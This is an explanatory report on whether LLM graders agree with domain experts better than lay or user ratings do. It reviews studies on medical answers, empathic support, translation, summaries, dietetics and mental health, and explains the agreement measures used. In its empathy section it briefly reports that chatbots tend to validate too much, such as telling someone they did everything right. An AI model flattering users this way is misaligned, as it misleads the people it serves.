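# Do model graders agree with experts better than user ratings do?

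## What is being compared, and how is agreement measured?

People who build or buy AI systems need to tell good outputs from bad ones. A specialist in the relevant field can do this, but specialists are slow and expensive. Most evaluation therefore relies on one of two cheaper sources, either ratings from users or scores from a second language model instructed to grade the first. The two often disagree, and then it matters which is closer to what a specialist would conclude.

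Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a baby with a high fever. The reply kindly recommends fluids, light clothing and a fever medicine, and the parent gives it five stars. A physician would notice that the reply never mentions the baby's age. An infant under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care, and the reply gives the parent no reason to seek it. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) used this omission as an example of missing information when instructing the physicians who assessed 888 chatbot replies, nearly all from late 2024. Those physicians marked between 5% and 13% of the replies unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Serious errors in medical answers seem to be mostly omissions. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation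 Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the benchmark from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which uses consultation cases that physicians annotated for potential harm.

A model grading the fever reply may score it well if the instructions mention accuracy, clarity and warmth, since nothing in the reply is false. The model will probably fail it if the instructions call for a warning about young infants.

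### Who does the rating

In this report, an expert is a person with recognised training in the field of the output, such as a physician for the fever question or a lawyer for a contract. A lay rater is anyone without that training. A model grader, also called an LLM judge or an autograder, is a language model that scores or compares outputs.

Research papers tend to blur the difference between two kinds of lay rater, users and crowd workers. A user, like the parent above, rates a conversation they started for their own purpose. A crowd worker earns a small fee for judging material that somebody else asked for. The user knows what they wanted, what they had already tried and sometimes what happened next, while the crowd worker has only the text and the question on the screen.

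In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and models rate 200 text conversations in which one person shared a personal problem and the other offered support. The people who had shared the problems also gave ratings on six of the questions. Crowd workers agreed with them at a median of 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and experts at 0.11. Crowd workers came closer, but 0.33 is still too low to treat their ratings as interchangeable with those of the people concerned, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that part of the agreement reflects a shared habit of rating generously. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in written posts with the writers' own labels, and found agreement between 0 and 0.45 on the same kind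 of scale, for both human annotators and language models. The posts were not AI outputs, but judging them involves the same obstacle of having to infer another person's experience.

The right grade can also depend on the user's background. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected real ChatGPT histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a model grade the health conversations for safety twice, once in isolation and once with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. About one in four of the conversations that passed in isolation failed when the grader had the profile. Users know this background, though not necessarily that it matters, while crowd workers usually know none of it.

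Most studies that report on lay people tested crowd workers or volunteers in a similar position. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, for example, 300 participants who were not the patients rated doctors' answers from an online health platform alongside AI answers that physicians had labelled as high or low in accuracy. Such findings apply to user ratings only if we assume that patients would have reacted as the participants did.

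### How a model grader works

A developer writes a prompt that tells the model to act as an evaluator and lists the criteria. A program inserts the original question, the output to be graded and sometimes a reference answer, which the developer believes to be correct. The model then generates text, typically a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, and the program extracts the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme, taken from an earlier survey, in which the model receives an evaluation type, a set of criteria, an item and an optional reference, and returns a result, possibly with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

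Three formats cover nearly all of the practice.

With a **single score**, the grader rates one output on a numerical scale. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rate each ChatGPT reply from 1 to 7 on the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the safeguards. The model then gave an overall safety score on the same scale. They counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk, a cutoff they describe as their own convention.

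In a **pairwise comparison**, the grader picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran each comparison twice with the order reversed and counted a win only if the same output won both times, because models tend to favour answers in a particular position. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, which makes the format expensive for comparing many systems. It can also miss a fault that both outputs share. In the fever case, one reply can win even if both omit the warning about young infants.

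A **rubric checklist** breaks the judgment into criteria that an output either meets or does not, such as "tells the parent to seek emergency care if the baby is under three months old". *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in adolescents' mental health conversations, tried four prompt formats on eight conversations that clinicians had reviewed. Scoring one criterion at a time produced more ratings with a clear majority decision than the other formats, and made the ratings easier to compare with the clinicians' comments.

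Zheng and colleagues, who wanted a cheap substitute for human preference votes on chatbots, did much to popularise model grading. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories ranging from roleplay to mathematics, and Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and a human labeller agreed in 85% of the comparisons where neither called a tie, and two human labellers agreed in 81%. This is the source of the often-repeated claim of over 80% agreement, "the same level of agreement between humans". Excluding ties removes more than a third of the votes, and with ties included the figures were 66% and 63%.

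These results provide little evidence about specialist work. The 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they were not trained in every subject the questions covered, from coding to the humanities. Zheng and colleagues also concentrate on helpfulness and acknowledge that they largely neglect safety. Nor did they compare model graders and lay users against the same experts, because MT-Bench had a model grader and supposed experts but no lay group, while Chatbot Arena had real users voting on their own questions, which is rare and valuable, but no experts who looked at the same conversations.

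### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it is nearly useless when one verdict is rare.

Suppose an expert reads 100 answers and marks 10 of them unsafe. A lay rater calls all 100 safe and so agrees with the expert on 90 of them, which is 90% agreement. A model grader flags 15 answers as unsafe, including 8 of the expert's 10. It has 7 false alarms and 2 misses, so its agreement is 91%. The two scores differ by only one percentage point, although the model grader found most of the unsafe answers and the lay rater found none.

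Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts at their overall rates but assigned them at random. For the lay rater, p_e is 0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.00 = 0.90, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the model grader, p_e is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is 0.13 / 0.22, or about 0.59.

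| | Answers flagged | Correct flags | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Model grader | 15 | 8 | 91% | 78% | 0.59 | 0.79 |

A lower percentage agreement can come with a higher kappa. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared a human's labels with those of a classifier that sorts health messages into a dozen intents, and found 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. With so many categories, chance agreement was only 0.17, so 82% was a much better result than the 91% in the table. They reported kappa beside the percentage because some intents were more common than others in their sample, which had raised chance agreement.

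Macro-F1, in the last column, handles rare verdicts differently, by taking the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A verdict's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the rater's uses of that verdict that were right) and recall (the share of the true cases that the rater found). For "unsafe", the model grader has a precision of 8/15, a recall of 8/10 and an F1 of 0.64; for "safe", its F1 is 0.95. Averaging the two makes the 10 unsafe answers count as much as the 90 safe ones. The lay rater's F1 is 0 for "unsafe" and 0.95 for "safe".

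A summary figure of either kind does not show whether a grader's errors are misses or false alarms, and in the fever case a miss is far worse. Checks of graders often cover only one kind of error. One of the two researchers behind the ChatGPT study read a sample of conversations and identified a concrete failure in each of the 128 that the model had rated high-risk. This check cannot reveal the risky replies that the model missed, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out.

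Scores on a scale need something more forgiving, since a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

The scale has k points, o_ij is the share of items that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. On a five-point scale, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/16 and a four-point gap a weight of 1.

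Rank correlation, usually Spearman's or Kendall's, measures how similarly two raters order the items, regardless of the scores they give. Chehbouni and colleagues note that early studies validated model graders mainly through correlations with human scores. A high correlation can hide disagreement about the scores themselves. If an expert scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a grader scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but percent agreement is zero, ordinary kappa is −0.23, and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.71. A developer who only wants to pick the best answer can use this grader, but one who blocks every answer scored below 3 will block twice as many as the expert would.

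*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on scoring answers against a reference answer. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human consensus, but only 27 also passed a kappa-based test of agreement with individual humans.

Some studies also use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement among any number of raters and works even when some ratings are missing. For numerical scores, some use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters.

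Comparing agreement figures across different measures or scales requires care. In the empathy study, the experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on a three-point framework and 32.0 on a seven-point one, while weighted kappa was higher on the seven-point framework (0.60, against 0.46). F1 alone would suggest that the experts found the seven-point questions much harder, but Kumar and colleagues explain that F1 treats a near miss on a long scale as a complete error, and that random guessing scores lower when there are more categories.

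### The expert agreement benchmark

Whether 0.59 is a good kappa for a model grader depends on the expert agreement benchmark, which is the level of agreement experts reach with one another on the same task. A widely used convention calls anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" on every task, even though tasks differ greatly. In Han and colleagues' study, where raters had a reference answer, pairs of human annotators averaged 0.801, so a grader at 0.59 would fall well short. The experts in the empathy study had a median of 0.58, so a grader at 0.59 would be doing about as well as a trained person.

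It has to be specific to the question, not just the task. The same empathy experts agreed at 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences, but at only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. To judge exploration, a rater can look for a question in the reply, while judging understanding requires guessing what one stranger meant and how another took it.

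Model graders tend to do worse on items that humans disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. A model grader with a two-way scale matched the winning label at a rate of 0.755 where that label had two of the five votes, and 0.93 where all five people agreed. The average agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many contentious items the researchers include.

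Model graders can agree with human annotators more often than the annotators agree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators chose the more satisfying of two dialogues. They agreed with one another 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189) and with two model graders 59.0% of the time on average (kappa 0.337). The annotators' low agreement with one another suggests that the 59.0% reflects a hard question and noisy human answers more than poor grading.

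Part of such an advantage can come from how agreement is calculated. Researchers often compare experts with one another in pairs but compare the model with the experts' majority or median, which is less noisy than any single expert. Suppose three experts and a model each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, independently. Any two experts then agree 68% of the time. The experts' majority is right about 90% of the time, so the model agrees with it about 74% of the time and appears to beat the experts by six points, though it is no more accurate than any of them. The empathy study has this asymmetry. Han and colleagues avoid it by comparing the model with each human separately and averaging the results.

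Some otherwise careful studies don't measure how often experts agree with each other. Draelos and colleagues assigned each patient question to only one physician because they lacked the capacity for more, so nobody can tell how often a second physician would have objected to the same replies. A single expert's verdict is an uncertain standard. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* still disagreed after two calibration sessions, and physicians who graded the same material for HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, also disagreed.

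To find out whether model graders or user ratings come closer to experts, then, a study needs all three groups to rate the same items and answer the same questions about them. The result is a pair of numbers, lay raters' agreement with experts and the model's agreement with experts, and the agreement among the experts is what makes either of them interpretable. (How many expert labels it takes to tell the two numbers apart is a separate statistical problem.)

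The model grader and the lay raters have to be compared on the same items because kappa depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers. If the model grader from the worked example were used on a set where half of the answers are unsafe, with the same rates of misses and false alarms, its kappa would rise from 0.59 to about 0.72. A reader who compared the grader's kappa from one study with the lay raters' kappa from another could mistake the effect of a different mix for a difference in skill.

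The groups also have to answer the same questions. If patients say whether an answer helped them and physicians say whether it was safe, the two groups can disagree without either being wrong. Kumar and colleagues come close to the full design. They gave all three groups the same questions about the same conversations, although their lay group consisted mainly of crowd workers. Everyone received minimal training, so they regard their expert figures as a lower bound. Matching the questions is harder with ordinary user ratings. The parent's five stars, for example, did not answer any stated question, and may have meant that the reply was safe, clear, or only reassuring.

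## Where have model graders matched experts better than lay raters did?

The empathy study by Kumar and colleagues is the most direct evidence that a model grader can come closer to experts than lay raters do, because experts, lay raters and models all rated the same material. The evidence from machine translation is older and less clear, and a recent study of news summaries gives some indirect support.

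### Empathic communication

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework, which is a set of questions about the supportive replies and a scale for answering them.

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions on a five-point scale, about empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME, here applied to replies to mental health posts on Reddit, has three questions on a three-point scale, about warmth, exploration and understanding.
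- Perceived Empathy has nine questions on a seven-point scale. Six of them ask how the reply would make the other person feel, for instance understood or cared for.
- Lend an Ear, which Kumar and colleagues developed themselves, has six questions on a five-point scale. Three cover things a good supporter does, such as encouraging the other person to elaborate, and three cover things to avoid, such as dismissing their emotions.

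The experts were three members of the research team: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. For three of the datasets, the crowd scores came from the researchers who had published the data. For Lend an Ear, the team recruited 150 crowd workers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model grader in the main analysis.

Across the 21 questions, the experts agreed with one another at a median weighted kappa of 0.58. The model agreed with the experts at a median of 0.60, and the crowd workers at 0.33. In their discussion, Kumar and colleagues give the crowd's median as 0.20. But 0.33 is the figure in their results, and it is also the median of the 21 values in their table, so it is the one to use. (All these figures come from the preprint of June 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026, according to Northwestern University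 (2026).)

The model came closer to the experts than the crowd did on 18 of the 21 questions. The exceptions were fluency, relevance and "emotional reactions", which is EPITOME's name for expressing warmth or concern. The table shows these three and some of the others.

| Question | Experts with one another (median) | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
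| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Cared for (Perceived Empathy) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The crowd leads by a wide margin only on relevance. Each value is based on 50 conversations, so the differences on fluency and emotional reactions could easily be due to chance.

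The last row is more worrying because dismissing someone's emotions is arguably the most harmful behaviour on the list, and the model was barely better than the crowd at recognising it. Kumar and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and prompted each of the three models in two ways. None of the six combinations had a kappa above 0.14 on this question. Clear cases of dismissal may be rare in the sample, which would make a high kappa harder to achieve, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations.

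It is much safer to conclude that models beat crowd workers than that they match experts. The model scored 0.60 against the experts' 0.58, but it had the easier comparison because it was compared with the experts' median. The result also depends on the model and the prompt. In the supplementary table of all six combinations, median agreement with experts ranges from 0.40 (GPT-4o with scored examples) to 0.57 (Claude with step-by-step reasoning), and even Gemini's values differ from those in the main table. All six medians are below the experts' 0.58 and above the crowd's 0.33.

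The crowd workers had the same advantage, but most of them got far less guidance than the model. The model's prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication, with examples of weak replies and better alternatives, and three conversations with the experts' scores. These instructions came from the same team whose experts set the standard. The comparison is reasonable as a test of two practical methods, because a developer can write such a prompt too and crowd workers tend not to read long guidelines. It is weaker evidence about whether models understand empathy better than lay people do.

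The model also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two levels of agreement was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd. A developer who has a few experts rate a small sample can therefore get a rough idea of which questions the model will handle badly, though this guess can fail, as it does for "dismissing emotions". The developer would learn very little about crowd workers this way.

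### Why the crowd's scores differed

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and the models' scores usually fell between the two. Weighted kappa penalises scoring higher overall, so part of the crowd's lower agreement with the experts could come from generosity rather than a failure to tell better replies from worse ones.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by mostly the same team, gives some support to this reading. It reports that participants reliably recognised replies that met the normative criteria as more expressive of empathy. Lay people may therefore recognise a good reply and still score a poor one too high.

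But generosity doesn't explain everything, as one conversation from Lend an Ear shows. In this dataset, a person supports a simulated partner who describes a problem at work. The supporter in this conversation replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the partner's emotions, because it turns one person's bad experience into something everybody goes through. One crowd worker agreed. Another thought it validated the partner's emotions, a third that it encouraged elaboration and a fourth that it demonstrated understanding. The experts and the model found that the supporter never encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding in the whole conversation. The crowd gave scores of 2 and 3 on these questions, where 1 means "not at all".

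In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave credit for good intentions, while the experts judged the words.

In a second example, from EPITOME, the disagreement is more a matter of degree. A supporter asked a lonely person whether there was anyone in their life they could reach out to. The experts called this a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings because it was superficial and left the person to do the work of getting support. The crowd worker gave it the highest score.

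Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowd workers nor averaging their scores closes the gap with experts. The EPITOME workers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 annotations. Their agreement with experts on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings was still 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the experts themselves. In Lend an Ear, a median of three crowd workers rated each conversation. On all six questions, their average scores agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

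The evidence against training is weaker than this suggests. Of the four crowds, the trained workers agreed with the experts most, with values of 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37. On two of the three questions, they agreed with the experts' median more than a typical pair of experts agreed with each other, though EPITOME's short scale and different questions may explain some of this. Averaging the ratings of more than three people would cancel more of the individual noise, but it wouldn't correct for generosity that all the raters share.

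People wrote all of the supportive replies in the study, so it did not test model graders on AI outputs. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) that a typical fault of chatbots is validating too much, for example by telling someone that they did everything right. None of the 21 questions covers excessive validation, so a grader could do very well on all of them and still reward a chatbot for flattery.

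### Translation

Translation researchers doubted lay ratings well before anyone prompted a chatbot to act as a judge. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which people score translation systems. It also holds one for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, usually by comparing them with a human reference translation. The metrics that best reproduce the human scores win. Some metrics count shared words or letters, while others use a pretrained language model to compare meanings. In 2020 none of them followed written grading instructions, so they were predecessors of today's model graders.

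Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, checked the human scores themselves. They had professional translators assess ten translations of each of two test sets from the 2020 competition, one from English into German and one from Chinese into English. Three of the German translations and two of the English ones were by humans, and the rest were by machines.

The translators marked individual errors rather than giving an overall impression. They read each segment (roughly a sentence) in the context of the full document, highlighted every error, up to five, and assigned each a category and a severity. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, adds 5 points to the segment's score. A minor error adds 1, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A segment with one major mistranslation and one awkward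 phrase therefore scores 6, and a perfect one scores 0. Three translators rated each segment, and Freitag and colleagues averaged their scores.

Across systems, the official human scores correlated weakly with the translators' judgments for German and negatively for English. Almost all of the metrics matched the translators' judgments better than the official scores did, with an average Kendall rank correlation of 0.64 for German and 0.44 for English.

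The official raters misjudged one of the German human translations, which a linguist had produced by rewording an existing translation as freely as possible. They placed it last of the ten, although the professional translators had placed it third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

This study only partly supports the claim that metrics beat crowd workers, though people often cite it as evidence for that. The official raters for German were researchers and translators. For English they were crowd workers, who never saw the Chinese text and could only compare each translation with a human reference.

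For a cleaner comparison, Freitag and colleagues also had new crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate both test sets on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The professionals' simple scores ranked the systems in much the same order as the error marking did, so the experts' advantage doesn't depend on the more elaborate method. For the eight Chinese-to-English systems, the crowd workers' ranking correlates with the experts' at only 0.14, well below the average metric's 0.44. For the seven English-to-German systems, it correlates at 0.81, above the average metric's 0.64. (Both crowd figures follow from the published rankings.) With so few systems, swapping a couple of them changes the correlation considerably. Still, the results give decent support for choosing metrics over crowd workers for Chinese to English, but none for English to German.

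The figures of 0.64 and 0.44 cover machine translations only. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations, the averages dropped to 0.12 and 0.16. The experts considered the human translations clearly better, and gave machine translations into German 2.9 times as many error points. The metrics could put similar systems in roughly the right order, but they missed the largest difference in quality in the dataset.

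Large language models have since taken over part of this work, with mixed results. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) summarises the 2025 round of the metrics competition. Metrics based on large language models were the best at scoring whole systems, but older metrics that measure similarity to a reference translation did better on individual segments. Locating errors exactly was the hardest task. The best automatic systems reached an F1 of 9–13%, counted by the characters they marked, against 47% for human annotators. A model grader can therefore help a company choose between two translation systems, but it is not reliable enough to identify which words in a contract are wrong.

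The title of *REBEAL* (2026) claims that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics fail to detect this. If this is correct, the situation of 2020 has reversed, and metrics have a new version of the same problem. A metric that rewards similarity to a reference will give a translation a lower score for improving on that reference.

### News summaries

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether models and people find the same items difficult to judge. They used SummEval, a 2021 dataset of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims). Cong and colleagues had 17 small open-weight models score the summaries in the same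 way.

An average score mixes the quality of a summary with the strictness of the people who rated it. To separate the two, Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in psychometrics:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

The left side is the log of the odds that a rater gives a score of c + 1 rather than c. These odds rise with the quality of the summary (θ) and fall with the strictness of the rater (ρ), the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension (δ), and the size of the step from c to c + 1 (τ_c). Cong and colleagues fitted this equation separately to the human ratings and the model ratings, then compared the two sets of quality estimates.

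For the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation with the estimates from all eight human raters was 0.408. It rose to 0.688 when Cong and colleagues used only the three experts. Dropping the five crowd workers should normally make the human estimates noisier and lower the correlation. The rise suggests that the crowd workers' ratings had moved the human estimates away from a ranking that the experts and the models shared.

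This supports the pattern from the empathy study, but only indirectly. The 0.408 measures how well models agree with crowd workers and experts pooled together. The missing number is how well the crowd workers alone agreed with the experts.

The warning comes from the second part of the analysis. The fitted Rasch model predicts each rater's score for an item, and Cong and colleagues treat the item as hard for a group if the group's scores are far from the predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 4 from each of three raters. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 on one item deviate by 0.33 on average, while scores of 1, 5 and 5 on another deviate by 1.67, so the second item counts as harder.

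Models and people agreed little on this measure. The correlation in hardness was 0.092 even between the experts and the larger models, which agreed fairly well on quality. Noise probably explains some of the low correlation, because a deviation averaged over three experts is imprecise, and noise pushes any correlation towards zero.

The differences between the four dimensions are more reliable, since each dimension covers 1,600 items. An item counted as hard for a group if its deviation was above that group's own median. In the comparison of all models with all human raters, 75% of the consistency items were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. The gap on consistency remained when Cong and colleagues compared only the larger models with only the experts.

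Judging consistency requires checking each claim against the article, which small models may struggle to do. A classifier trained on features of the articles and summaries, such as length and the number of digits and negations, could partly predict which items would be easy for people and hard for models, but it was not very accurate (0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A developer who sends a grader's output for human review only where human raters tend to disagree would therefore miss many of the cases that the grader handles badly. The largest of the 17 models had only 14 billion parameters, though, and stronger graders may judge consistency better.

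### Paid raters and real users

In all three tasks, the text contains nearly everything a rater needs. An expert in empathic communication can point to the phrase that dismisses someone, a translator can compare two sentences, and anyone can check a summary against its article. The case of the baby with a fever is different because a physician has to already know that age matters. Szymanski and colleagues got results much less favourable to model graders in dietetics and mental health, two fields where judgments often depend on such knowledge.

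The material also doesn't come from current models. The translations are from 2020, the summaries come from systems from 2021 or earlier, and people wrote the supportive replies. Current models' outputs contain fewer obvious faults, and both model graders and lay raters may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

Most importantly, the lay raters in these comparisons were not users rating something they had asked for. The exception is the people who had shared their problems in the Perceived Empathy data, whose own ratings raise a separate question.

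User ratings of translations and summaries would probably agree with experts even less than the crowd workers' ratings did, even if users care more about the result. Someone who needs a Chinese text in English usually can't read Chinese, and in Freitag and colleagues' data about 70% of the error points for machine translations from Chinese were for accuracy. Many of these errors leave a fluent English sentence with no sign of a problem. The WMT crowd workers could compare each translation with a reference translation, which users don't have. Summaries pose a similar problem because people often ask for one to avoid reading the article.

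Emotional support is harder to predict, because the person who shared the problem knows how the reply felt.

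## Where do model graders side with lay people instead of experts?

In dietetics and clinical psychology, a model grader agreed with crowd workers more often than with specialists. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that model graders generally agree with experts better than user ratings do. Trained and general readers also disagree about creative writing, but it is much less clear which group model graders resemble.

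### Dietetics and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 prompts on dietetics and 25 on mental health, covering topics such as food allergies, managing a disease through diet, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered every prompt. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each prompt in their own field. They also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate, and briefly explained their choices.

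GPT-4, the model grader, made the same comparisons. Ten crowd workers per field from Prolific, whom Szymanski and colleagues call lay users, answered only which response was better overall.

| Agreement on the better answer overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
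| GPT-4 with lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with lay raters | 76% | 76% |

The abstract gives only the 68% and 64% figures, which are for GPT-4 acting as an expert. GPT-4 did worse with its ordinary prompt. Agreement of 60% is weak, since a coin toss between two options would reach 50%.

The gap between the groups is large, but the sample is small. All of GPT-4's percentages in the table are multiples of 4, which suggests that they are based on 25 prompts. If so, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 16 dietetics prompts and with the lay raters on 20. Szymanski and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the difference, but a chi-squared test on 16 and 20 out of 25 gives a p-value of about 0.2. Pooling the two fields lowers it to about 0.05. Treating every rater's choice as a separate observation would give a much smaller value, but ten people judging the same 25 prompts do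 not provide 250 independent observations.

A bigger problem for anyone choosing between model grading and user ratings is that the study compares GPT-4 with the experts and with the lay raters, but doesn't report how often the lay raters agreed with the experts. In dietetics, that agreement could be anywhere from 44% to 84%, if the published figures count prompts. GPT-4 would then have differed from the lay raters on 5 of the 25 prompts and from the experts on 9. If the 5 are all among the 9, the lay raters and the experts both chose the answer GPT-4 rejected on those 5 prompts. They then disagree only on the other 4 and agree on 21, or 84%. If the 5 and the 9 don't overlap, the two groups agree on only 11, or 44%. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64%, so the lay raters may have been closer to the dietitians than GPT-4 was, or much further away.

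So the study is decent evidence that GPT-4 chose more like a lay person than a specialist, but it isn't evidence that a developer would have done better by asking lay people.

The written explanations suggest where GPT-4 and the experts disagreed. GPT-4 mostly praised detail and completeness, and often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one. The experts wanted only as much detail as a client could use. One psychologist liked a response that was "short, sweet, and to the point" partly because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which case more information could cause needless worry.

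The experts also objected to content that GPT-4 did not flag. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it took a couple of nonspecific symptoms and told the person what condition they probably had. A dietitian thought that an answer to someone with diabetes should have warned about the dangers of the ketogenic diet. GPT-4 tended to repeat details from the answers, while the experts brought in things they knew from practice. On one point they mostly agreed, since both favoured answers that sent people to a professional. (GPT-4 produced its explanation only after it had made its choice, so the explanation may not describe what drove the choice.)

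### Telling the model to act as an expert

Szymanski and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with an expert persona, using a prompt that told it to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. In both fields, its agreement with the experts rose by four points and its agreement with the lay raters fell by four points. But four points is one prompt out of 25, so each change could come from a single borderline judgment.

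The persona brought no consistent benefit on the narrower questions. On accuracy in dietetics, agreement with the experts rose from 56% to 67%, and on professional standards in mental health it rose from 64% to 73%. On personalisation in dietetics it fell from 56% to 44%, and on clarity in mental health it fell from 70% to 40%. Each field had only about ten questions of each kind, so even the 30-point drop amounts to three answers. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the persona made GPT-4 favour more technical answers, which psychologists considered harder on clients.

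This kind of prompt gives the model a role but doesn't list what someone in that role would check for, such as premature diagnosis. Its small effect is therefore weak evidence about how much a rubric written by specialists could help.

All three models in this study are several generations old, and a current grader may well detect a missing warning about the ketogenic diet. The figures describe GPT-4 in 2024, and applying them to today's graders would require a new test.

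### JUDGE-BENCH

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared models with human raters on a much larger scale in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* They combined 20 existing datasets of human ratings into JUDGE-BENCH, which has over 70,000 items. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, rated the same items, usually with the same instructions as the human raters.

Bavaresco and colleagues found that all 11 models correlated better with non-experts than with experts on the datasets with graded scores. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They also note that Aguda and colleagues reported something similar in 2024.

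The result covers many models besides GPT-4, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the experts and non-experts mostly rated different things. In one dataset, non-experts judged how plausible a reply was in a telephone conversation. In another, experts scored English-to-German translations. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was 0.66 on the telephone replies and 0.22 on the translations. The difference may reflect the raters' expertise, but it may equally reflect how hard translations are to grade.

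All the models agreed better with people on human-written text than on machine-generated text. The telephone replies came from humans and the translations from machines, so this difference alone could make models look closer to non-experts.

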